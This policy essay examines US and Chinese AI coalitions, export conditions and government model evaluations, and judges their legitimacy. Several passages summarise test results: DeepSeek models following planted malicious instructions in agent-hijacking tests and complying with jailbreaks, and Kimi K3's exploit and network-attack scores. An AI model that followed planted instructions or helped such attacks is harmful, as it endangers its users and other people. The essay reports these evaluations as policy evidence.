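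Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Those partners get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure before everyone else gets the model. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly creates no licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

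Foreign access does not legally depend on this review. A developer can skip it and still sell abroad, and no foreign government has to do anything to benefit from it. But the order affects when foreigners get a model. If the government and its chosen partners get access first, and those partners are all American, a bank in Frankfurt starts looking for flaws in its software weeks after a bank in New York. That delay matters a good deal when the model is unusually good at finding such flaws. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 worked roughly this way. The company shared the names of its first partners with the government and described the arrangement as a short-term step while the two developed a repeatable process.

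Passing a review does not protect a developer from later restrictions. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as the think tank CEPA points out, yet Commerce restricted it three days after launch. Testers cannot be expected to find every weakness, so a government needs some way to act on new evidence. It could state in advance what kind of evidence would reopen a decision, so that developers and foreign customers would at least know what could change it. Without such criteria, critics could fairly describe the June controls as licensing by another name, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports some did.

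What foreigners can buy may also change in the longer term. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) foresees a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. A company could do this by varying the safeguards, which is already how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ. Such a system could be a fair safety measure if any hospital or power company that proved it was a genuine defender could get the stronger version, but it would be an alignment condition if the version depended on the customer's government and its ties to Washington.

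### From Safety Institute to CAISI

A reliable evaluator could make decisions about access to frontier models less arbitrary. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute tested advanced models, wrote guidance and worked with its British counterpart. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let it examine their models before release.

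In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told the new centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had tested for many of the same risks, so the focus changed less than the new name suggests.

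The larger change was an explicit focus on rivals. CAISI now has to compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. It also has to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation of American technology. The following month, the White House used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censor their answers.

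Some of this is ordinary security work, since a government has good reason to look harder for a backdoor in a rival's model than in one from a company it can inspect. But a buyer in Jakarta may want to know about backdoors in both, and nothing in CAISI's remit suggests that it would tell the buyer about a backdoor in an American model. CAISI is also supposed to both measure risks impartially and argue for American companies abroad. Its staff may well keep the two jobs apart, but a foreign government cannot easily confirm that.

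CAISI still tests American models, but in the Fable 5 case the public learned of CAISI's assessment of the safeguards from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a good result. CAISI usually publishes its findings on Chinese models itself.

### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version of R1, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The testers ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on their own machines, so the results do not cover DeepSeek's app or its handling of customers' data.

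The main findings answer quite different questions.

| What CAISI measured | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions | Security of the user |
| Resistance to a common jailbreak | The same model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | Misuse against other people |
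| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Accuracy and propaganda |
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Capability |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | Value for money |

The first two results could support a safety condition. A user whose agent sends passwords to a thief suffers the same harm whether the developer is in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and a government could set the same maximum failure rate for both developers. The jailbreak result is especially striking because DeepSeek could have improved it a great deal with methods its competitors already used.

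One weakness of the comparison is that DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while three of the four American models were closed. A company that runs a closed model can put extra filters around it, so some of the gap may come from how companies serve their models rather than how carefully they trained them. The gap still matters to customers, who care about what they get, but nationality is a doubtful explanation for it.

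The test of political narratives is harder to turn into a condition of access. It measures how often a model repeats one government's claims, and there is no matching test for claims that the US government favours. A government that wanted a neutral rule would need to test for misleading claims from many governments, in several languages, and should keep that score separate from the security results.

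The cost comparison has nothing to do with danger. Buyers may find it useful, but including it in a study of "shortcomings and risks" makes the study look more like a sales argument than is fair given its security tests.

### What the Kimi K3 assessment measured

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was narrower, which is partly why it was better suited to comparing models. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI released their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The timing is valuable because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after publishing its parameters.

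The testers used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is to run any code the attacker likes, so its score must have come from earlier stages of the attacks. The most capable closed models achieved that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

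The score is less exact than it looks. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of such problems, and each counted only as a pass or a fail, the standard error would be

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 41) ≈ 0.073

This gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or a range from 18% to 46%. Partial credit would probably narrow the range somewhat. The eight-point lead over the earlier open-weight model could still be partly due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 20 complete attacks almost certainly is not.

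In the second test, the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. With them on, a ranking by usefulness to a criminal might be the reverse, because a stronger model that refuses to help may give an attacker less than a weaker one that complies. This affects what a safety condition should measure.

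### When a rival's evaluation can be a neutral condition

Foreign governments and companies have little reason to accept a test just because the United States calls it technical. They would have much better reason if every supplier took the same tests, the methods were published, there was a way to appeal, and the consequences followed from the score.

Using the same tests for every supplier is complicated because open-weight and closed models fail in different ways. Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so a test needs to measure the model's raw ability. For a closed model, it needs to measure how much an attacker can get past the safeguards. A fair rule could judge both by how much harm a determined outsider could do with the system on a fixed budget. That would be harder on open-weight developers, including American ones, but it would not depend on anyone's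 nationality.

Developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, and publishing a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards helps attackers. Evaluators can keep individual questions secret while publishing the type of test, the computing budget and the pass mark. A second institute can then check the work with its own questions.

Evaluators need to run a test enough times for its pass mark to be reliable. Suppose a government rejects any system that completes the simulated network attack in more than 20% of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% should fail, but it would pass about 38% of the time if tested with ten attempts, and about 2% of the time with a hundred. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of £65 for one full attempt on a similar exercise, so a hundred attempts would cost only about £6,500.

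To appeal, a developer needs to know what it did wrong and needs someone other than the original decision-maker to review the evidence again. Anthropic won its reversal by negotiating with the department that had issued the order, and it had lawyers, famous customers and years of contact with officials. Neither Moonshot nor a small company in Brazil would have any of these advantages in Washington. An independent retest would help all three companies, and in Anthropic's case it could have settled fairly quickly whether other models gave attackers the same help.

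Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale that could make such a retest easier. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is especially useful because it would stop a government from singling out one model for something its competitors also do. Companies should not have the final say on a scale for their own products, but governments could adopt a good draft and set the limits themselves.

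The fourth requirement is that **the score determines the consequences**, and American practice is weakest here. The Kimi K3 assessment came with no stated consequence, and the order against Fable 5 cited no published score. If CAISI had announced in advance which result would delay a release, then applied that rule to both companies, outsiders would have learned much more about its purpose than they could from either case alone.

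A government that meets all four requirements may still struggle to persuade others if its evaluator has an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI packages, issues export licences and runs negotiations such as the one with Anthropic. Its finding that known hijacking attacks failed against the Chinese model GLM-5.2 suggests that its testers are willing to report results that favour a competitor. Joint work with Britain also helps, though Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. Results would be more credible if an institute in a country such as Singapore or India could repeat the tests on both American and Chinese models and publish its findings without Washington's permission.

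## Exclusive membership in the American and Chinese AI coalitions

Washington grants and refuses licences by itself, but since late 2025 it has also been recruiting countries into Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. China launched its own organisation in July 2026. A government can join either one by signing a text that commits it to very little. It is less clear whether a government can join both, because American officials have drafted a letter telling their partners that they cannot.

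### What Pax Silica's members promise

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed that day: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, in the copy that Lithuania's government published, is about 500 words long and has no legal force.

Signatories agree to cooperate on investment security, act against dumping and overcapacity, and help enforce each other's rules on sensitive technology. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by turning to reliable suppliers. In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. Nobody gets a fixed number of chips or a licence exemption.

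Members can therefore be treated very differently. Qatar and Singapore both signed a further Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026. By 23 November, Qatar had its chip agreement, while Singapore was on the November licence list.

The declaration contains no AI safety duty, such as a requirement to test models, report accidents or delay dangerous releases. The closest it comes is recognising that "trustworthy systems" are essential to the members' security and prosperity. Its undertakings on sensitive technology are security conditions, but weak ones, because they mostly require each country to enforce rules it already has.

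The text does not mention China either, but dumping and overcapacity are common Western complaints about Chinese industry. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as competing with China on AI supply chains. Still, signatories do not have to drop Chinese suppliers or stay out of other organisations.

Governments joined quickly because they had so little to give up. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, as members after a second summit in June 2026, although other lists count Taiwan as an observer. Italy signed at the end of July. American officials had described the coalition as a way to unite the countries with the most advanced technology companies, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). That description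 fits the Netherlands better than Paraguay or El Salvador. Bean notes that critics find Pax Silica unfocused and its membership inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the United States also offered a wider group a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and investment in data centres. They also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together, which would give foreign companies a larger role than they have in the American export packages.

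MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation, but the actual wording is milder. Signatories favour rules that help people "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems", and a government could argue that compulsory safety tests do this. But no signatory has to require such tests, and the statement clearly leans towards lighter regulation.

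The statement also supports "trusted" models, both open and closed, but does not define "trusted". Read literally, the term might cover a Chinese open-weight model that passed a security audit, although Commerce would not allow the same model in an export package. Like the declaration, the statement has no clause about membership of other groups.

Some companies have prepared for stricter terms than either text contains. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework in February 2026 designed for Pax Silica's "compliance demands". G42 had reason to expect that Washington would want more than a signature, because it had already broken with Chinese suppliers to get American chips.

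### Security work in Panama and San Francisco

A plan from August 2026 would turn some of these general aims into checks on actual goods. The United States wants a platform to certify AI supply chains, starting in Panama, where much of the world's cargo passes through the canal. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the Panama cargo-verification project at $50 million and also lists a proposed $250 million fund. It is not yet clear how the United States will pay for either one or monitor the results.

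A certificate could be a good security condition if it depended on seals, inspections and shipping records, because Chinese and Japanese shippers could then earn one in the same way. If goods failed because of their supplier's nationality, the certificate would be another provenance rule. The difference matters to Panama because it earns money from ships of all countries.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is the coalition's most detailed security text so far. Ten countries signed it: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying what needs protection. It covers sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence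 or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems.

Most of this concerns theft, sabotage and hostile control, so it fits the definition of a security condition well. The signatories also call themselves "aligned partners" and want to reduce dependence on untrusted suppliers, which adds an element of geopolitical alignment. One of their five proposed working groups, on AI security and resilience, could take up the testing of dangerous models, but its title suggests that it would focus on protecting AI systems rather than protecting people from them.

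### The draft letter

In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that it would exclude them from the American coalition if they also joined China's framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the officials described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a "commitment" rather than a subscription, and never mentioned China by name.

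Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the letter. The country joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's agreement in July, and it has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need. American officials had reason to worry, because China had used its near-monopolies in some minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, and Pax Silica is supposed to make such retaliation harder.

There appears to be no public confirmation that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether its wording would change first, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". A month later, 何 still described it as something Washington was preparing. The department may have sent it privately, softened it or dropped it, so although the draft is good evidence of what some officials wanted, it does little to show that a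 rule is in force.

There is no sign that the United States has punished a country for joining both groups. Kazakhstan still appears on lists of Pax Silica members. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did Germany, Italy or the European Union, so its absence is weak evidence of punishment. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported in September that Singapore's government was considering an invitation to the Chinese organisation, yet Singapore was among the declaration's ten signatories in November.

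The leak may have discouraged countries from joining China's organisation, even though the warning itself was not sent. The organisation gained nine members between mid-July and mid-August, and in November news reports still put its founding members at 38. But the most willing countries had probably joined already, and a count of founding members might leave out countries that joined later.

If the department enforced the letter as drafted, it would impose an almost purely alignment-based condition. A country that joined the Chinese organisation would lose its place even if it had excellent export controls and well-guarded data centres, while a careless country that stayed out would keep its place. The condition would also be new, because neither American text contains an exclusivity clause, and some of the 35 had signed only the looser of the two.

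The best defence of exclusive membership is that a coalition can't share sensitive plans with members who might pass them to a rival. That would justify restricting certain documents or projects to members who pass security checks, but hardly expelling a country from a statement about venture capital and research partnerships. The San Francisco Declaration points to a narrower solution, in which a smaller group takes on more demanding security work while the others stay in the wider coalition.

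The letter is also hard to reconcile with what American officials tell foreign audiences about sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" at a summit in India in February 2026. Sovereignty would normally include a country's freedom to decide how many organisations to join.

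### China's organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

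The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total had reached 38 by mid-August.

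Only some of WAICO's members are American adversaries. China, Cuba, Iran and Russia are countries of concern in the American export programme, but Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also members and want American chips. Those three are on the November licence list, though probably not because they joined WAICO, since Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is on it too.

WAICO's stated membership terms are undemanding. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes it as open to all sovereign states, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China welcomed "all parties" a month before the signing. China has not announced any requirement that members buy Chinese technology, leave Pax Silica or pass a security check.

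WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" systems, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several of its neighbours. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software. None of these functions obliges members to keep unsafe models off the market.

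The organisation's politics may make such an obligation unlikely. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, traces the organisation's approach to a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" that China submitted to the United Nations in July. A government that joined because of that doctrine would probably not want inspectors from Shanghai or anywhere else testing its systems.

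WAICO is also still being set up. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first founding member to approve the agreement through its domestic procedures. WAICO has had little opportunity to pressure anyone, so its good record on this point is weak evidence so far.

Members could still become dependent on China without any formal pressure. Milev (2026), in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, argues that the organisation does not need authority to influence how the world uses AI. Technical standards are the most likely route. For example, members might adopt a common standard for connecting AI models to government databases, written mostly by Chinese engineers because China sends the most people to the meetings. Chinese products would then be compatible from the start, while an American or Indian company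 would have to pay to adapt its own. After a few years of buying compatible products, a ministry could find it expensive to switch.

American supporters of full-stack packages hope to gain customers' loyalty in much the same way. The Chinese version might tie members less tightly if it relied on open-weight models, though the ties would be tighter if members also came to need Chinese cloud services, chips and maintenance staff.

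### Beijing's complaint about closed circles

Chinese state media objected to the San Francisco Declaration within days. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) on 24 November. The next day, its *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten countries of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. China's government had already said it opposed making countries choose sides, and a Chinese official quoted by China Daily had rejected "closed and exclusive" models of development.

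The complaint is fair as a comparison of the two coalitions' membership rules. WAICO admitted Kazakhstan a few weeks after the country signed up to Pax Silica, and no Chinese equivalent of the August letter is publicly known. Chinese companies' open-weight models are also available in countries whose governments have joined neither group.

But openness suits China's position. American firms have most of the advanced chips, so a country that has to choose may well choose them. As the second-largest supplier, China gains more if customers can buy from both countries. Its preference for open membership may be sincere, but China has not yet had to give anything up for it.

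WAICO is open to "all sovereign states," but this wording leaves out Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan has taken part in Pax Silica from the beginning.

China is also much less open when it controls the scarce item. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It suspended the rule for a year after a truce with Washington. The rule closely resembles the American chip rules that Beijing condemns, because it covers goods made and sold abroad if they contain a small amount of Chinese material. In November, Chinese officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Like the American ban on Chinese models, this excludes products based on their country of origin.

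Beijing has a good case against exclusive membership, but its case against exclusion in general is weak because China imposes its own restrictions through national law. A country can belong to WAICO on easy terms and still need China's permission to obtain the minerals it wants.

Pax Silica, unlike WAICO, has led to at least one dispute over sovereignty. The Philippines plans an industrial zone for the coalition on land north of Manila. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency developing the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. The Philippines refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors.

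### The network of safety institutes

A third international group does work on safety. In November 2024, officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not among the founding members. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it.

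Its members compare methods for testing AI systems and run joint exercises. In an exercise led by Singapore, they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi and Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Such a result is useful to Swahili speakers in Nairobi whichever country built the model. Later exercises covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

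The founding members agreed to cooperate on research and testing, but the network cannot approve a model or block its sale. Members did not have to buy American technology, give up Chinese technology or stay out of other groups. Seven of the ten founders have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so governments evidently see no conflict in joining both.

The network is least neutral in how it admits members. It began as an American and British project among friendly governments, and it has no public criteria that would let any country with a competent institute qualify. China had no obvious counterpart to send in 2024, but several Chinese institutions formed an AI safety association in February 2025. Members might reasonably withhold the details of dangerous tests from a rival while still comparing ordinary methods with it. Chinese developers are also less likely to accept the network's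 results if China is not a member.

### What each group asks for

| Group or text | Safety | Security | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | No duty | Yes, in general terms | None |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | No duty, and a preference for light regulation | General references to trusted technology | None |
| Draft American letter, August 2026 | None reported | None reported | Yes, if sent and enforced |
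| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | No stated duty | Yes, in more detail | No formal ban, but members call themselves "aligned" |
| WAICO | A general aim, with no required test | No published requirement | None published |
| Network of safety institutes | Joint testing, with no pass mark | No general requirement | None, but China is not a member |

Pax Silica is mainly a coalition for security and trade, and the exclusivity comes from a letter that Washington may never have sent. WAICO asks for neither exclusivity nor proof of safety. The network does the most for safety but has no chips, minerals or investment to offer, so it cannot reward a country for testing its models or penalise one for refusing. The two coalitions can offer these rewards, but a government cannot currently get better access to chips from either one by making its AI systems safer.

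## Whether mixed conditions make a club illegitimate

A government may sell its technology on whatever terms its treaties allow, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. But clubs often also want other countries to respect their rules and help enforce them. When American officials justify chip rules by the danger of cyber-espionage and weapons of mass destruction, they are asking for that cooperation on the grounds that the rules protect everyone. Other countries have less reason to agree if some of the rules are really about geopolitical alignment.

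### A right to rule

*Legitimacy* here means a right to rule that outsiders have reason to respect. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this right from a widespread belief that an institution has it. Both differ from popularity. Paraguay may have joined Pax Silica because it accepts the coalition's authority or because it wants investment, and its signature alone doesn't show which.

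For Buchanan and Keohane, ruling includes making rules and penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. A club that withholds chips from countries that reject its rules is therefore ruling, even though it has no police. If the club is legitimate, those countries have some reason to comply even with rules they dislike. Buchanan and Keohane set the standard for legitimacy lower than justice because governments that disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

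They do not think that consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments that sign treaties have no right to speak for their people, and a weak state hardly chooses freely if staying out would ruin it. They make the second point about the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it applies at least as well to a club whose leading member controls most of the world's advanced chips. In their view, an institution normally needs the continuing consent of democracies, and they add three standards. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and it loses some of its claim to legitimacy if a feasible alternative would do much better. And it must have *integrity*, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals.

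Outsiders often cannot check any of this, so Buchanan and Keohane also expect an institution to justify its important policies in public and give critics the information they need. They compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who will not let a mechanic look at it, so the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong. The national-interest decision on American export packages has no scoring formula, which gives outsiders similar grounds for suspicion.

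Suppose a group of states offered chips to any country that tested its most capable models, held back the dangerous ones and stopped buying from Chinese suppliers. The club would probably do well on benefits, since neither existing coalition rewards a country for making its AI safer. It would do even better without the supplier condition, but dropping it may not be feasible if Washington refused to share chips without it.

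The supplier clause does more harm to the club's integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund repeatedly relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A safety club that let an ally skip a test would be relaxing its standards in much the same way. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine its own goals, and exclusive membership could have that effect on a safety club.

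For example, suppose ten developers are each about to release a dangerous model. An open club tests all ten and catches 60% of the problems, or six models. An exclusive club tests only six developers but, because its members share more secrets, catches 80%:

6 × 0.8 = 4.8 models

The exclusive club gets worse results than the open one even though its tests are better, and it would need perfect tests to do as well. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the excluded developers would have cooperated. If Chinese companies would never submit to the tests, excluding them does not make the results worse.

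### The argument from blurring

The case against mixed conditions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The club claims authority over outsiders because it protects everyone from a shared danger.
2. Some of its conditions do not reduce that danger.
3. Outsiders bear the costs of those conditions under a reason that is not the real one.
4. The club's claim to authority is therefore weaker.

The first premise is not true of most existing groups. Pax Silica's founding text is about supply chains and contains no safety duty, and the American export programme openly aims to reduce dependence on adversaries. Neither has ever had a safety mission, so critics cannot accuse them of betraying one. The premise fits the November chip rule better, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defends the rule partly by citing the harm that advanced models could cause. It would fit a future safety club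 best.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the condition. It probably holds for the sale of ByteDance shares by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, but probably not for G42's removal of Huawei equipment. A critic has to show that the premise holds for each condition separately. Showing that a condition also helps American companies is not enough, because a rule can reduce a danger and also make money for somebody.

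The third premise makes two claims, one about costs and one about reasons. A Singaporean data centre operator bears a real cost when it waits for a licence while its American neighbour files monthly reports. It is less clear that a country bears a cost when it receives no chips, since nobody has shown that Washington owes it any. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for the mistake of assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it can. Withholding chips that a club does not owe is not enough to make the club illegitimate.

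A critic can argue that mixed conditions make a club illegitimate without proving that officials lied about their reasons, which few outsiders could do. Officials may believe the reason they give, or they may have two reasons and mention the more respectable one. The integrity standard compares what an institution does with its stated purpose, so the critic only has to show that the stated danger would not justify the burden the condition imposes, a weaker premise that is much easier to defend than an accusation of lying.

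It is harder to determine how much a bad condition discredits a club's other conditions. A health ministry could respect a club's biological weapons test while accepting its ban on Chinese suppliers only to get chips. A bad condition doesn't logically invalidate a good one, but the ministry can judge them separately only if it can check the test for itself. If the evidence is secret, the ministry has to rely on the club's honesty, and a condition that looks like a pretext is a reason to doubt the rest. Mixing conditions therefore does more harm in a club that keeps its evidence secret than in one that publishes its methods.

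### What defenders of a mixed club can say

Defenders can reply that security against a rival also reduces danger. If the Chinese army would use advanced AI for cyberattacks, keeping chips from it protects people in many countries, including nonaligned ones. This is a good defence of chip controls and customer checks but a poor one of a whole alliance programme, because almost anything that weakens China could then count as safety, including taking a school software contract from a Chinese company. Defenders need to connect each condition to a specific harm it would prevent, and also count the harm it could cause, such as a Chinese developer no longer sharing test results with foreigners.

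Another reply is that an openly declared alliance deceives nobody. That is correct, and it fully answers the integrity complaint. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) makes a respectable case for closed trade agreements, because outsiders have little reason to join if they get the benefits without the obligations. It also says such agreements are expected to let others in once they are ready to accept the obligations. An AI alliance on those terms would exclude outsiders, but it would not be dishonest.

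But the alliance loses some authority by being open about its geopolitical aims. A state that has no quarrel with China has reason to respect a rule against dangerous models, but no comparable reason to respect a rule that helps one side win. It may still comply to get chips, but that doesn't mean it accepts the alliance's authority. The alliance also has to state its aims before governments sign. The State Department's draft letter would have told 35 governments that they had joined an exclusive coalition only after they had signed a text with no clause saying so.

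The third reply is that motives matter less than results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane would also accept an institution that falls short on one or two standards if the alternatives were grim and it was able and willing to improve. A mixed club that stopped people from using AI to make a pathogen would deserve support even from countries that disliked its politics.

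This is probably the most persuasive reply, though it makes the club's legitimacy depend on results that a new club does not yet have. Motives also help predict results, because a government that cares mainly about loyalty will be tempted to drop the tests as soon as an important ally fails one.

### The same line in trade law

Trade lawyers have argued about disguised motives since the 1940s. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, limits how governments can restrict one another's trade but has separate exceptions for protective measures and for security.

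Article XX provides exceptions for measures such as those necessary to protect human life or health. A government may ban a dangerous toy, but must not use the ban to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade. If it bans Chinese toys with lead paint but admits Italian ones with the same paint, it will struggle to use the exception. This test is close to asking whether an equally risky AI system from an allied country would fail the club's safety conditions.

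Article XXI is more permissive. A government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the article has no clause against disguised restrictions. But the action must concern nuclear materials, arms, or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". During the drafting in 1947, the American delegate warned against an exception so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

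No panel interpreted the article until *Russia—Traffic in Transit* in 2019 (reprinted at length in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and had banned some of them from crossing its territory. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security claim. The United States, a third party in the case, called the matter "non-justiciable".

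The panel disagreed with both, then ruled for Russia. It held that:

- whether an emergency exists is a matter of fact that a panel can judge, and ordinary political or economic differences do not amount to one;
- a government may define its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel its trade interests;
- the measures must be at least plausible as protection for those interests;
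- if they are, the government decides for itself whether they are necessary.

A government must also explain itself more fully when its emergency is further from armed conflict. Russia said very little, but that was enough because its conflict with Ukraine was close enough to war. *Separating the political from the economic* criticises the plausibility test as circular and argues for a stricter assessment of the Russian restrictions. The criticism is fair, since a measure can be connected to a conflict and still do little for anyone's security. But even this lenient test requires more explanation than Commerce has given for putting Brazil on the November licence list.

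The United States lost on the same article in December 2022. It had cited national security to impose duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, but exempted some suppliers, including Australia and South Korea. Raja (2022), in *Trade*, reports that the same three panellists heard separate complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. In the case brought by China, the panel found that the evidence did not show a war or other emergency in international relations, so Article XXI did not excuse the duties (WTO, 2022). It did not need to decide whether American officials were sincere. The exemptions also broke the rule of equal treatment among members, because they gave only some countries an advantage.

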